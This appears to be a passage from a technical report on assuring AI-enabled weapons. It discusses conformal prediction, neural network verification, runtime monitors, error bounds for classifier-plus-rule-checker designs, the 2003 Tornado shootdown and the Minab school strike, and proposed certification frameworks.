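The guarantee comes from ranking the new image together with the 99 by the score of each image's correct label. If the new image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the first 90, and then its correct label is in the set. The method is attractive because it needs no assumption about how the classifier works.

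Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that violations are "all too common". Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a tumour classifier on tissue images from some clinics and applied it to images from others. The promised coverage held for the original clinics and failed for the new ones. It also failed when they changed only the proportion of images with tumours. For a drone identifying tanks, the equivalent would be a road with fewer tanks. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the coverage, but an army seldom has that many correctly labelled images of a battlefield before the battle.

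Developers who lack labels can widen the prediction sets instead. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recover some of the lost coverage this way, but their theory requires a limit on how far the data have shifted, and an opponent has no reason to stay within it.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90 percent guarantee is an average over all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that a system can reach it by covering every familiar case and failing on the unfamiliar ones. If one vehicle in ten is an ambulance, the prediction sets could omit the correct label for every ambulance and still meet the guarantee.

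Average coverage is also a poor guarantee for a rule that permits an attack only when the set contains one label. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways in which a classifier with two labels can achieve 90 percent coverage. In the first, 80 percent of its sets contain only the correct label, 10 percent contain only the wrong label and 10 percent contain both. In the second, 90 percent contain both labels and 10 percent contain only the wrong one. Every attack the rule permitted in the second case would rest on a wrong label, even though the coverage guarantee would still hold. A weapon needs a limit on errors among the labels it acts on, which abstention with a tested threshold is meant to provide.

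### Proving that small changes leave the label alone

Neural network verification offers a mathematical proof about a single image. Take an image *x* that the classifier labels "tank", and allow every pixel to change by up to ε. The software tries to prove that, for every altered image *x*′ within those limits,

score_tank(*x*′) > score_k(*x*′) for every other label *k*

Verification software starts with a range for each pixel instead of a fixed value and calculates the range of numbers that each layer of the network could then produce. If the lowest possible score for "tank" is above the highest possible score for anything else, the software has proved that the network will label every image within those pixel ranges a tank. If the score ranges overlap, the software splits the problem into smaller cases and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

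An annual competition gives a good idea of what verification software can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The winning tool completed all 18 checks on the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. This is encouraging, because Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such proofs did not scale to many industrial networks. However, some of the 18 checks allowed only a single pixel to change.

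Formal verification is less advanced for object detectors than for classifiers. The competition's general object detector used a much smaller network than the original design and images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and the winner completed 66 of 72 checks. Formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models and data sets, according to *LipSSD* (2026). According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a comparison of tools for aircraft collision avoidance found none that was both scalable and complete (able in principle to settle every case).

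Classifiers that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One network in the competition, trained for verification on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, compared with 91.5 percent for the ordinary classifier that Dong and colleagues trained on the same photographs. For the competition network, the software could prove that 66.0 percent of the images were labelled correctly and would stay so if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. It reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.6 percent. A similar network labelled 57.2 percent correctly, and the software could prove that 35.5 percent would stay correct with changes of up to 8 steps.

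Verification tools can also find faults in classifiers. In 36 of 45 checks on three traffic-sign classifiers, the best tool found a small input change that altered the label, and no tool proved any label stable. However, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the competition's winner did so once. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

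A classifier can be proved stable on an image and still label it wrongly. The competition could count correct labels because people had already labelled the test images, but a drone in flight has no such labels to check against. If the classifier scores a farm truck 0.93 as a tank, the software may prove that no small change to the image would alter the label, and the weapon would then repeat the same mistake. Snow or a new viewing angle also changes most pixels by far more than 2 steps. Verification is best suited to ruling out one narrow weakness in a sample of images before use.

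### A monitor that does not trust the classifier

Since each defence leaves gaps, designers can surround the classifier with a runtime monitor, a component that observes the system in use and restricts or stops it at stated limits. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote templates for arguing that such an arrangement is safe, under a contract with Dstl. In them, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a learned sensor, a set of "guards" that check it and recovery functions that take over. Their examples come mostly from self-driving vehicles, but the structure also fits the drone on the road:

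| Guard | What it monitors | Possible check on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Environment guard | Whether conditions match those in testing | A light sensor detects that the road is too dark |
| Health guard | Whether the model is under strain | The label changes when software slightly alters the image |
| Behaviour guard | Whether inputs and outputs stay within known limits | A "tank" appears to move at 300 km/h |

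The guards compensate for one another's weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a test of stability can't replace an environment guard, because an unfamiliar object may get the same wrong label every time. Behaviour guards are often weak for classifiers, since "tank" is a normal output whether or not the object is a tank.

The argument requires designers to identify an operating region that is safe, still useful, and easier to describe than the learned model. The monitor must then detect when the system leaves that region and respond in time. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues use no machine learning in the guards or recovery functions, so that engineers can assure those parts by conventional methods.

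The report also insists that the guards should not fail for the same reasons as the sensor. A guard that uses the same camera image as the classifier may also miss dirt on the lens. Two models trained on the same pictures may both fail on the same new truck, and two systems that depend on satellite navigation may lose it at the same time. Using different instruments, data and computers reduces the risk. In one of the report's examples, a satellite-navigation guard removes 80 percent of false traffic-light detections, which is plausible because position depends little on how a lamp looks on camera.

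Adding similar sensors does not correct errors that they all share. If five sensors are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 99.1 percent of the time. But if one vehicle in twenty is of a type missing from all their training data, and all five fail on it, the majority can be right at most 95 percent of the time, however many similar sensors the designers add.

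When a guard raises an alarm, the recovery function may switch to other sensors, reduce speed, pause the operation, or abandon it and return to the start. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an "eyes closed" strategy in case every sensor fails. For a car, this may mean slowing down and stopping. In the split design, the simplest response is to mark the affected conditions as unknown, so that the rule-checker withholds permission.

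Frequent false alarms are a hazard in themselves. Suppose a guard makes one independent check a minute, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Over a two-hour mission, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. Operators may start to ignore the guard or switch it off. An opponent may also trigger the fallback on purpose, which Bloomfield and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack.

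### When holding fire is dangerous

For the drone on the road, holding fire is nearly always the safer choice. Soldiers who were counting on the strike may be harmed without it, but the drone does not kill anyone by mistake. The designers still have to decide where an armed drone goes after it aborts.

Holding fire is riskier when a ship or a town is under missile attack. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun shoot down incoming weapons, and Amoroso and colleagues say that their autonomy has military and humanitarian support because they react faster than people can. If a monitor in such a system classes the radar picture as unfamiliar and blocks it from firing, the missile may hit. Firing at everything unfamiliar is also dangerous, because the object may be an airliner.

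People in charge of weapons have both failed to respond to a real attack and fired on civilians by mistake. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS *Stark*, which had not fired in its own defence, and killed 37 sailors. A year later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

A simple calculation shows why the same fallback doesn't suit both weapons. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *a* the expected deaths if the system lets a missile through, and *b* the expected deaths if it fires at something else. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when

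*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

With 40 lives at risk on the ship and 200 on a possible airliner, the system should fire only if *p* is above 0.83. If the other possibility is a small unmanned aircraft with nobody near it, *b* is close to zero and even a weak suspicion is enough to justify firing. Beyond this calculation, the law requires the defenders to do everything feasible to verify the target. The calculation also needs a trustworthy value of *p*, and the classifier's score is a poor guide to *p* when an alarm has flagged the input as unfamiliar.

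A defensive system therefore needs a fallback that relies less on the classifier. The system could check speed and course from radar, a transponder reply, or a list of known flights, and release decoys and sound an alarm while it checks. Commanders can close the surrounding airspace or sea in advance to lower the chance of meeting an airliner. They can also decide before an attack which response applies in which area, because a supervisor with eight seconds to act can do little more than apply a decision that someone has already made.

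The choice of fallback also affects what an opponent will try. If unfamiliar radar returns always prevent a launch, an attacker has a strong incentive to make its missiles look unfamiliar. If they always trigger one, an attacker could use cheap decoys to exhaust the defenders' ammunition or provoke them into firing near civilian traffic. Testers should therefore try the fallback against people who know how it works and want to exploit it.

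## What can be guaranteed for the two parts together

A commander who sends the drone to the road will want to know how likely it is to attack something the orders forbid. Engineers can combine a proof about the rule-checker with a measured error rate for the classifier to give a guarantee for the whole weapon, since neither is enough alone. But the guarantee rests on assumptions, and people can easily find its figure more reassuring than they should.

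### The conditional guarantee

The sample rule for the road permits an attack if the object is a tank, it is inside the area, the time is within the period and no hospital is nearby. A guarantee based on this rule assumes that the rule-checker applies the rule correctly, which a proof can show. It also assumes that the rule captures the order, meaning that the order never forbids an attack when all four conditions actually hold.

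Now suppose that the weapon carries out a forbidden attack.

1. The rule-checker returned "permitted", so it received "true" for all three enabling conditions and "false" for the hospital.
2. The order forbids the attack, so in reality either an enabling condition was false or there was a hospital.
3. At least one of the reports was therefore wrong, and wrong in the direction that releases an attack.

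The chance that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This gives an upper bound:

P(forbidden attack) ≤ Σ P(enabling condition reported true but false) + Σ P(blocking condition reported false but true)

With invented figures for each object that the drone checks, the sum might look like this:

| Error | Chance per object |
|---|---|
| Reported as a tank, but something else | 1% |
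| Reported inside the area, but outside it | 0.01% |
| Reported within the period, but outside it | 0.0001% |
| Hospital nearby, but reported absent | 0.1% |
| Upper bound | about 1.11% |

Nearly all of the bound comes from recognition. A navigation receiver ten times as reliable would lower it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Each figure is a share of all the objects checked, whereas a false positive rate is a share of the non-tanks only. If the classifier labels 2 percent of non-tanks as tanks and half the vehicles on the road are tanks, the chance that any given object is a non-tank labeled as a tank is 1 percent. Engineers who don't know the mix of vehicles can use the false positive rate instead, because it is never smaller than this chance.

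The conditions also have to hold until the weapon strikes. If a rule requires that no civilian is within 50 metres of the target and a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, someone may walk into that area after the last check. The error figure for that condition has to account for such changes, which a test on still images does not measure.

If either assumption is in doubt, the bound needs an extra term for the chance that it is false. Engineers can estimate how often a processor fails, but nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that the drafters forgot something, such as friendly tanks. That risk is therefore outside the guarantee and falls to the people who review the rules.

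This style of argument is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers establish what one component does, given stated assumptions about the others. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) recommends it for robots because verifying the whole system at once would take too much computation. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) says that industrial systems assembled from separately designed modules have no formal guarantees of overall behaviour. That is slightly too strong for the split design, because the inequality is a formal guarantee, although engineers can only measure its inputs, not prove them.

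### Adding error rates and multiplying them

A designer might hope for a much smaller figure, because the weapon has to make two mistakes to attack a truck beside a hospital. If it labels 1 percent of trucks as tanks and misses 5 percent of hospitals, multiplying these rates gives 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000.

Multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. If both conditions come from the same camera, they probably aren't. The next table uses the same overall rates but lets both errors become more common in fog:

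| Weather | Share of the time | Truck labelled "tank" | Hospital missed | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.002% |
| Fog | 10% | 8.2% | 41% | 3.4% |
| Overall | 100% | 1% | 5% | 0.34% |

The two errors now happen together nearly seven times as often as the multiplication predicted. The table is still based on the assumption that the errors are independent within each kind of weather, so the true figure could be higher. If we don't know how the errors are related, the only safe upper limit is the smaller of the two rates, here 1 percent, because the two errors cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens.

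Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can link conditions that look unrelated. For example, "inside the area" depends on the navigation receiver, and so does "hospital nearby" if the drone looks up hospitals on a map. A 600-metre error in the receiver's position can make both wrong at once. The sum in the guarantee remains valid because it counts the shared failure twice and so overestimates the risk.

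Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, face the same choice when they estimate many error rates from one set of labelled data and want the probability that all the estimates hold. They add up each estimate's chance of being wrong, which is valid however the estimates depend on one another, and note that independence would justify a tighter figure.

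Testers who want to rely on the smaller product have to test for both errors together. By the 3/*n* formula, they need about 6,000 independent scenes of a truck beside a hospital, with no double error in any of them, to support a rate of 0.05 percent. Few armies will have that many scenes. Using a different instrument for each condition is usually easier, but fog, jamming or a faulty power supply may still affect both instruments.

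### Hospitals that nobody could see

The hospital's entry in the sum covers every case in which a hospital is present but the rule-checker receives "false". The classifier may fail to recognise a visible hospital, or smoke may hide the building. A test on clear pictures of hospitals measures only the first kind of failure.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 objects, 50 stand near a clinic that is missing from the map. Smoke or trees hide the clinic in 15 of these cases, and the classifier misses 5 percent of the clinics in view. If "nothing detected" counts as "no hospital", the system fails to report the clinic in all 15 hidden cases and about two of the other 35, or about 17 in total. If it reports the hidden cases as "unknown", and "unknown" also blocks an attack, the clinic is left unprotected only in the roughly two cases where it was visible but the classifier missed it.

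If smoke and trees hide the surroundings of other vehicles equally often, the precaution will also prevent the weapon from firing on about 30 percent of the tanks that have no clinic near them.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for learned components to report "unknown" when observations are missing or too uncertain. For a rule about the area within 500 metres of a target, the drone could record which ground its camera has covered in usable images. It would report "unknown" if any part of that area were missing from the record.

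A coverage record cannot reveal a clinic in a cellar. Because the camera has covered the ground above it, the system would wrongly report "no hospital". That error remains part of the combined error, and testing the classifier on pictures of recognisable hospitals cannot measure it.

### How many of the attacks would be wrong

Even with an error bound of about 1 percent per object, far more than 1 percent of attacks can be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon examines 1,000 objects on a mission and the only lawful targets are 20 enemy tanks. The classifier detects 95 percent of the tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects, so it flags 19 tanks and about 10 objects that are not lawful targets. If the weapon attacks everything the classifier flags, about a third of its attacks are wrong.

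It flags 19 real targets and about 10 of the 980 other objects. About 10 of 29 flagged objects, or 34 percent, are therefore wrong. The reason is the base rate, the share of lawful targets among the objects examined. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of targets detected and *f* the false positive rate,

share of flagged objects that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*)

The same classifier gives very different results on roads with different traffic:

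| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 84% |

The rule-checker can prevent some of these mistakes. Suppose that 40 percent of the wrongly flagged objects are in protected areas on its list, that no real targets are, and that it catches 95 percent of the flagged objects in those areas. It would then stop nearly 4 of the 10 wrongful attacks. About 6 of the remaining 25 attacks, or 24 percent, would still be wrongful.

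Even with a perfect list, a perfect navigation receiver and a proof that covered every case, about six wrongful attacks would remain, because the trucks hit in those attacks are in places where no rule forbids an attack. The 95 percent figure is optimistic if the same camera has to recognise the protected area, since the conditions that made a truck look like a tank may also hide the area. If the check caught only half of the cases, about 8 of 27 attacks would be wrongful.

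The false positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent to bring wrongful attacks below 1 percent of all attacks on this road, assuming the check works as first described. Supporting a claim to that rate would take roughly 10,000 independent tests without an error, on the kinds of vehicle that use the road.

The chance of a wrongful attack is about 0.6 percent per object examined, which is within the guarantee's bound, but the chance that any given attack is wrongful is 24 percent. Both figures are correct, but a commander deciding whether to launch needs the second, along with an estimate of how many lawful targets are on the road. That estimate may be the hardest number to get before a mission.

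### Verifying perception and logic together

The guarantee treats the classifier as a source of error rates. Since at least 2020, researchers have also tried to analyse a learned component and the logic that uses its output as one system. Most of the recent examples concern vehicles. The closest civilian parallel is automated driving, where perception supplies facts to formalised traffic law. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) survey this field in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and find significant difficulties in connecting perception to the law.

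In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) checked two networks that used images from the same dashboard camera. One detected red lights and cars ahead, and the other chose between braking and accelerating. The rules required braking for a red light or a car in front, and prohibited braking and accelerating at the same time. The team converted the rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications and attached them to the networks' outputs. Standard software for verifying networks could then calculate how far a small change in the pixels might move the final result.

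The images were 240 by 320 pixels and each network had six layers, which is large for this kind of proof. The software proved that the rules would stay satisfied for 96.8 percent of test images at the smallest pixel change, and for none at a change a hundred times larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the larger change is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Because the software used an approximation, the rules might still hold where it found no proof.

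The property also checks the two networks only against each other, not against what is on the road. If one network misses a red light and the other accelerates, the rules still count as satisfied.

Another approach replaces the camera with a mathematical model of what it would record. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this approach to an emergency braking system in which a network uses a picture to estimate the distance to an obstacle. The analysis divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and reached a result for every cell, whereas an earlier method had left 38 percent undecided. The car stops in time from every state in 6,536 of the cells and can crash from at least one state in each of the other 3,464. The analysis took 1,043 hours of graphics processor time.

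That is an advance, but the images were greyscale and only 32 by 32 pixels. The guarantee also covers only the artificial camera, and no proof connects it to a real one. For this test, the team used an older image generator that reproduced the structure of the scene poorly. A newer generator produced more faithful colour images, and with it the team decided just over 80 percent of the cells in 550 hours.

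In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) count how often a network confuses each position of a taxiing aircraft with every other position, instead of modelling the camera. They feed those error rates into a model checker along with the steering logic. The network's size doesn't matter, because the model checker uses only its error rates. The 24-layer network they tested estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 percent of bright pictures and 54 percent of dark ones.

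From a good starting position, the aircraft strayed too far from the centre line with a probability of at most 3 percent in bright light and 55 percent in the dark. When the team pooled the pictures, the figure was 31 percent, which describes neither condition. The method also treats errors at different steps as independent. If a reflection on the tarmac misleads the network for ten seconds, the errors are correlated, as with consecutive video frames of one truck, and the model ignores this. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build models meant to err on the pessimistic side by using ranges of probabilities instead of single values. They tested these models on automatic braking with a modern object detector in a driving simulator.

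The closest design to a classifier joined to a rule-checker is a "shield", a program that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction to produce a set of possible situations. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them, so uncertainty about the situation can block an action. They tested the shield on a simulated taxiing robot with 15 possible positions and headings, but did not give a safety guarantee for the system with imperfect perception, leaving that to future work.

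Scarbro and Mangal (2026) provide such a guarantee. They estimate a range for each error rate from labelled data, then track a range for the probability of each situation, given everything the system has reported so far. In their worked example, the chance that the system is in the safe one of two situations starts between 40 and 60 percent. After another reading, it is between 54 and 87 percent. The shield uses the lowest value, 54 percent, so it blocks the action if the required level is 60 percent.

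If every permitted action is safe with probability at least β and the system takes *H* actions, the whole run is guaranteed to be safe with probability at least βᴴ. This assumes, as in the tests, that a safe action never leads to an unsafe situation by chance. With β at 0.95, the strictest level tested, the guarantee for 20 actions is about 36 percent. The runs may be much safer than this in practice, but the proof does not show this.

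The full method was practical on problems with 16 and 50 possible situations but impractical on those with 82 and 344. Four true-or-false conditions, as in the sample rule for the road, produce 16 combinations, and six produce 64. Other factors also affect whether the method is practical, but these results suggest that joint verification of this kind is close to its limit with a very short order. Ordinary checks of a rule-checker, by contrast, can cover twenty conditions.

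On the 50-situation problem, in which a robot crosses a grid with obstacles, 6 percent of simulated runs ended in failure, 80 percent got stuck because the shield had blocked every action, and the other 14 percent finished. Getting stuck would be easier to accept for the drone on the road, where it means holding fire, than for a taxiing aircraft, where it is a nuisance. Even so, a commander might not keep a weapon that finished so few of its missions.

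### The Tornado that looked like a missile

The two best-known wrongful attacks that bear on this analysis show how false conditions can combine, though neither involved a learned classifier joined to a rule-checker. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software classified radar tracks by fixed criteria such as speed and flight path, and the battery's crew fired the missile.

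The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Its criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent the aircraft a signal asking it to identify itself but got no reply, and the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of identification signal it should have been able to use.

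The guarantee's enabling condition, "the object is an anti-radiation missile", was reported as true when it was false, and its blocking condition, "the object is friendly", was reported as false when it was true. The lack of a transponder reply should have been treated as "unknown". Blocking fire on "unknown" would have been risky for the battery, since a real missile doesn't reply either and the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

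The crew's decision was meant to be a further safeguard, but it relied on the same symbol on the screen and the same missing reply. Equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace had not arrived. A person who sees only the software's conclusions shares its errors, so multiplying the software's error rate by the crew's would have greatly understated the risk.

The board also judged the battery's rules of engagement too weak to prevent an attack on a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. The accident therefore involved both false conditions and a failure of the guarantee's assumption about the rules. A proof that Patriot followed those rules would not have corrected their weakness.

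### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reports at least 175 deaths and describes the cause as an American "targeting error". Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

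Erfan's newsletter relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. The headline goes further than the officials did, since AI is only one of the four factors they named. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

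A more specific account is available only third-hand. Bloomberg published it in June, the Russian state outlet RT summarised it, and E. Pluribus Unum (2026) reposted the summary on a web forum as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. According to this summary, American records listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and an analyst who discovered in 2019 that it was a school entered the correction in a tool with no link to the official database used to prepare strikes.

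If that is right, one outdated record caused two conditions to be reported wrongly. The site was reported to be a military facility and not a school, but the reverse was true. Planners who treated these as separate checks would have gained nothing from the second. A better image classifier might not have helped either, if its task was to find the building that the record described. A limit on the age of records might have helped, because both conditions would have become "unknown" until someone looked at the site again.

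The causes remain in dispute. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an event. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether any AI system helped to select the school, or whether a person checked the record before the strike.

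## Proposed ways to certify such systems

After two men died in the loss of the Tornado, the Royal Air Force's board traced the accident to the software's criteria, a silent transponder, missing equipment and weak rules. Before approving a weapon, a certifying authority has to look for all these kinds of fault and decide whether the evidence justifies using it. Researchers and defence officials have proposed several ways to make that decision. They disagree about whether to certify a whole weapon or its parts, and most do not say how many mistakes are acceptable.

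### An assurance case for the drone

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose a single process for all military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Most of them work for the U.S. Department of Defense's AI office. Under their process, every system needs an assurance case with the same top claim: within a defined scope, the system will achieve what its users intend without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service. Developers split that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

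For the drone on the road, the top claim might be that, with version 7 of the classifier and version 3 of the rules, fewer than 1 in 100 of its daylight attacks will hit something that the law or the orders forbid. The claim needs three branches:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The classifier's error rates stay below stated limits in each kind of scene | Independent tests, organised by a method such as AMLAS | The road has vehicles or weather that the tests left out |
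| Rules | The rule-checker applies its rules correctly, and the rules capture the orders and the law | A proof of the logic, and scenarios with answers from officers and lawyers | The drafters forgot friendly tanks |
| Connection | Each condition means what the rule assumes and arrives in time, and no firing command bypasses the check | Tests of the joined system, including deliberate faults | "Nothing detected" arrives as "no hospital" |

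Engineers need the connection branch before they can combine the proof and the measured error rates into one conditional guarantee.

All three branches have to hold, so the case can be no more certain than its weakest branch. Suppose the assessors are 99 percent confident in the rules branch, 95 percent in the connection and 70 percent in recognition. Their doubt about recognition is mainly over whether the test images resemble the road. The chance that all three hold cannot exceed 70 percent. The doubts add up to 36 percent (1 + 5 + 30), so the chance is at least 64 percent. A better proof would barely change either figure, while a week of filming on the road might raise both a great deal. These percentages are judgements, but they help assessors decide what to work on in the next month.

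The connection between security and safety is easy to neglect because often no single team is responsible for it. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, a security team looks for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software but doesn't check whether altered input could mislead the model. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Each team approves its own part, and nobody notices that an altered image could make the robot act dangerously.

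The process has three phases. Developers first write the claims, decide what evidence would support them and determine who must accept it. They then test, correct and retest the system until the reviewers accept the top claim. The last phase continues throughout the system's use, with monitoring, incident investigations and regular reassessment. Reusing the results of existing safety, security and legal reviews is meant to save time.

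The process sets no limit on errors or risk and doesn't specify which office must accept the case. Developers set the criteria that reviewers use, with guidance from their own organisations. A team with a deadline could therefore write a modest claim and meet it. Independent reviewers could refuse such a claim, but the framework leaves it to each programme to appoint them. Kapusta and colleagues say the process needs more detail before anyone can apply it.

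### Certifying layers or capabilities

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, require the body that certifies a system to be independent. They write about civil systems such as unmanned aircraft and domestic robots, and divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers:

- **Reactions.** Low-level control that responds to the surroundings, such as an autopilot.
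- **Rules.** Behaviour that explicit rules prescribe, such as the rules of the air.
- **Principles.** Reasoning for situations that the rules did not foresee, including when to break a rule. Pilots call the human version airmanship.

Different evidence suits each layer. For the rules and principles, Fisher and colleagues favour programs with explicit beliefs and goals, like the aircraft agent that ranked its plans, because engineers can then verify why the system chose an action. A certifier would treat a car that breaks the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit very differently from one that does so because it has calculated that speeding will avoid a crash.

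The drone's rule-checker belongs in the rules layer. Its classifier is harder to place but probably belongs in the reactions layer, since it responds to sensor data without explicit rules. People should handle the principles layer for a weapon, because software that can set a rule aside in an emergency could also set aside a prohibition on attack.

Fisher and colleagues suggest using the way authorities license people to work out what to verify. Examiners assume many things about a trained pilot that no regulation states. For software, regulators would have to write these assumptions down, including the things that no competent person would do. For example, the rule-checker needs an explicit rule against firing at a tank while friendly mechanics are repairing it, though a soldier wouldn't need to be told.

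Existing standards suit autonomous systems badly because certifiers often assume that a system has a finite list of hazards, that engineers can identify them all in advance, and that the list will not change. A classifier used in unfamiliar terrain may violate all three assumptions, and an opponent has an incentive to create new hazards.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose examining individual capabilities, such as navigation or facial recognition. They argue that autonomous weapons are not a distinct class like cluster munitions, since designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Many people worry about software that picks out human targets by their faces, but few worry about path planning. A law about "autonomous weapons" might also miss dangerous software that only advises people.

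Conn and colleagues propose two databases. A public, international one would list each capability with its intended uses, programming techniques and known risks. Developers would keep a longer one for each weapon, probably in secret. It would also cover the system's components and the questions that people must answer at each stage from design to deployment, so that investigators could trace a wrongful attack back to the decisions behind it. This idea comes from aviation, where investigators of a collision examine the aircraft's whole history as well as its last flight.

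In the worked example, facial recognition, testers would ask whether the software can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, how it handles disguise, and what "a recognition rate of 96%" means exactly. Every certificate should answer the last question. If the software matches 96 percent of wanted people and wrongly matches 4 percent of everyone else, it will wrongly match about 40 of every 1,000 passers-by who are not wanted. If instead 96 percent of its matches are correct, it makes one wrong match for every 24 correct ones.

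The databases would provide good material for an assurance case, but they include no standard that a weapon must meet, and nobody has to reject a weapon because of an entry. If each weapon's database stays secret, outsiders also cannot check whether its developers answered the awkward questions.

### Autonomy readiness levels

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The agency's call for proposals also asked for a prototype evaluation system. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each to explore a different approach. Arkin and colleagues, who include engineers from Lockheed Martin, propose "autonomy readiness levels" for testers, commanders and operators.

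The assessment works roughly like this:

1. Assessors start with the claim that the weapon acts ethically. They divide it into five claims, one for each of the Defense Department's principles for AI, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
2. They keep dividing these claims until they reach some that observations can support directly. The result is a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements that software can search.
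3. They describe a mission, and a simulator generates many variants of it. In the case of the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, for example, it might move the taxi or add people.
4. Before the simulation, they score the mission's difficulty and the weapon's capability, using its design and test documents. During the simulation, they score what it actually does, from sensing targets to deciding whether to attack.
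5. They combine the three scores into a level for each of the five principles.

Each level has a number for compliance with the law of armed conflict. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 is the minimum for compliance, which a military lawyer defines. Higher numbers show percentage improvements over that minimum. An optional letter marks ethical abilities beyond the law:

| Letter | Ability |
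|---|---|
| A | Double intention: deliberately reducing harm to civilians, and accepting some cost to do so |
| B | Honour: avoiding attacks that are lawful but dishonourable |
| C | Assurance about whether the war itself is just |
| D | Reasoning about context to help soldiers with hard choices |

The sample letters need revision. An A could be mistaken for a top grade, although it only names one ability. It is hard to see how software could provide the assurance that C stands for, since the justice of a war depends on why a government is fighting it. Arkin and colleagues also discuss how an attack may turn survivors against the attacker after the war, but none of the letters covers this.

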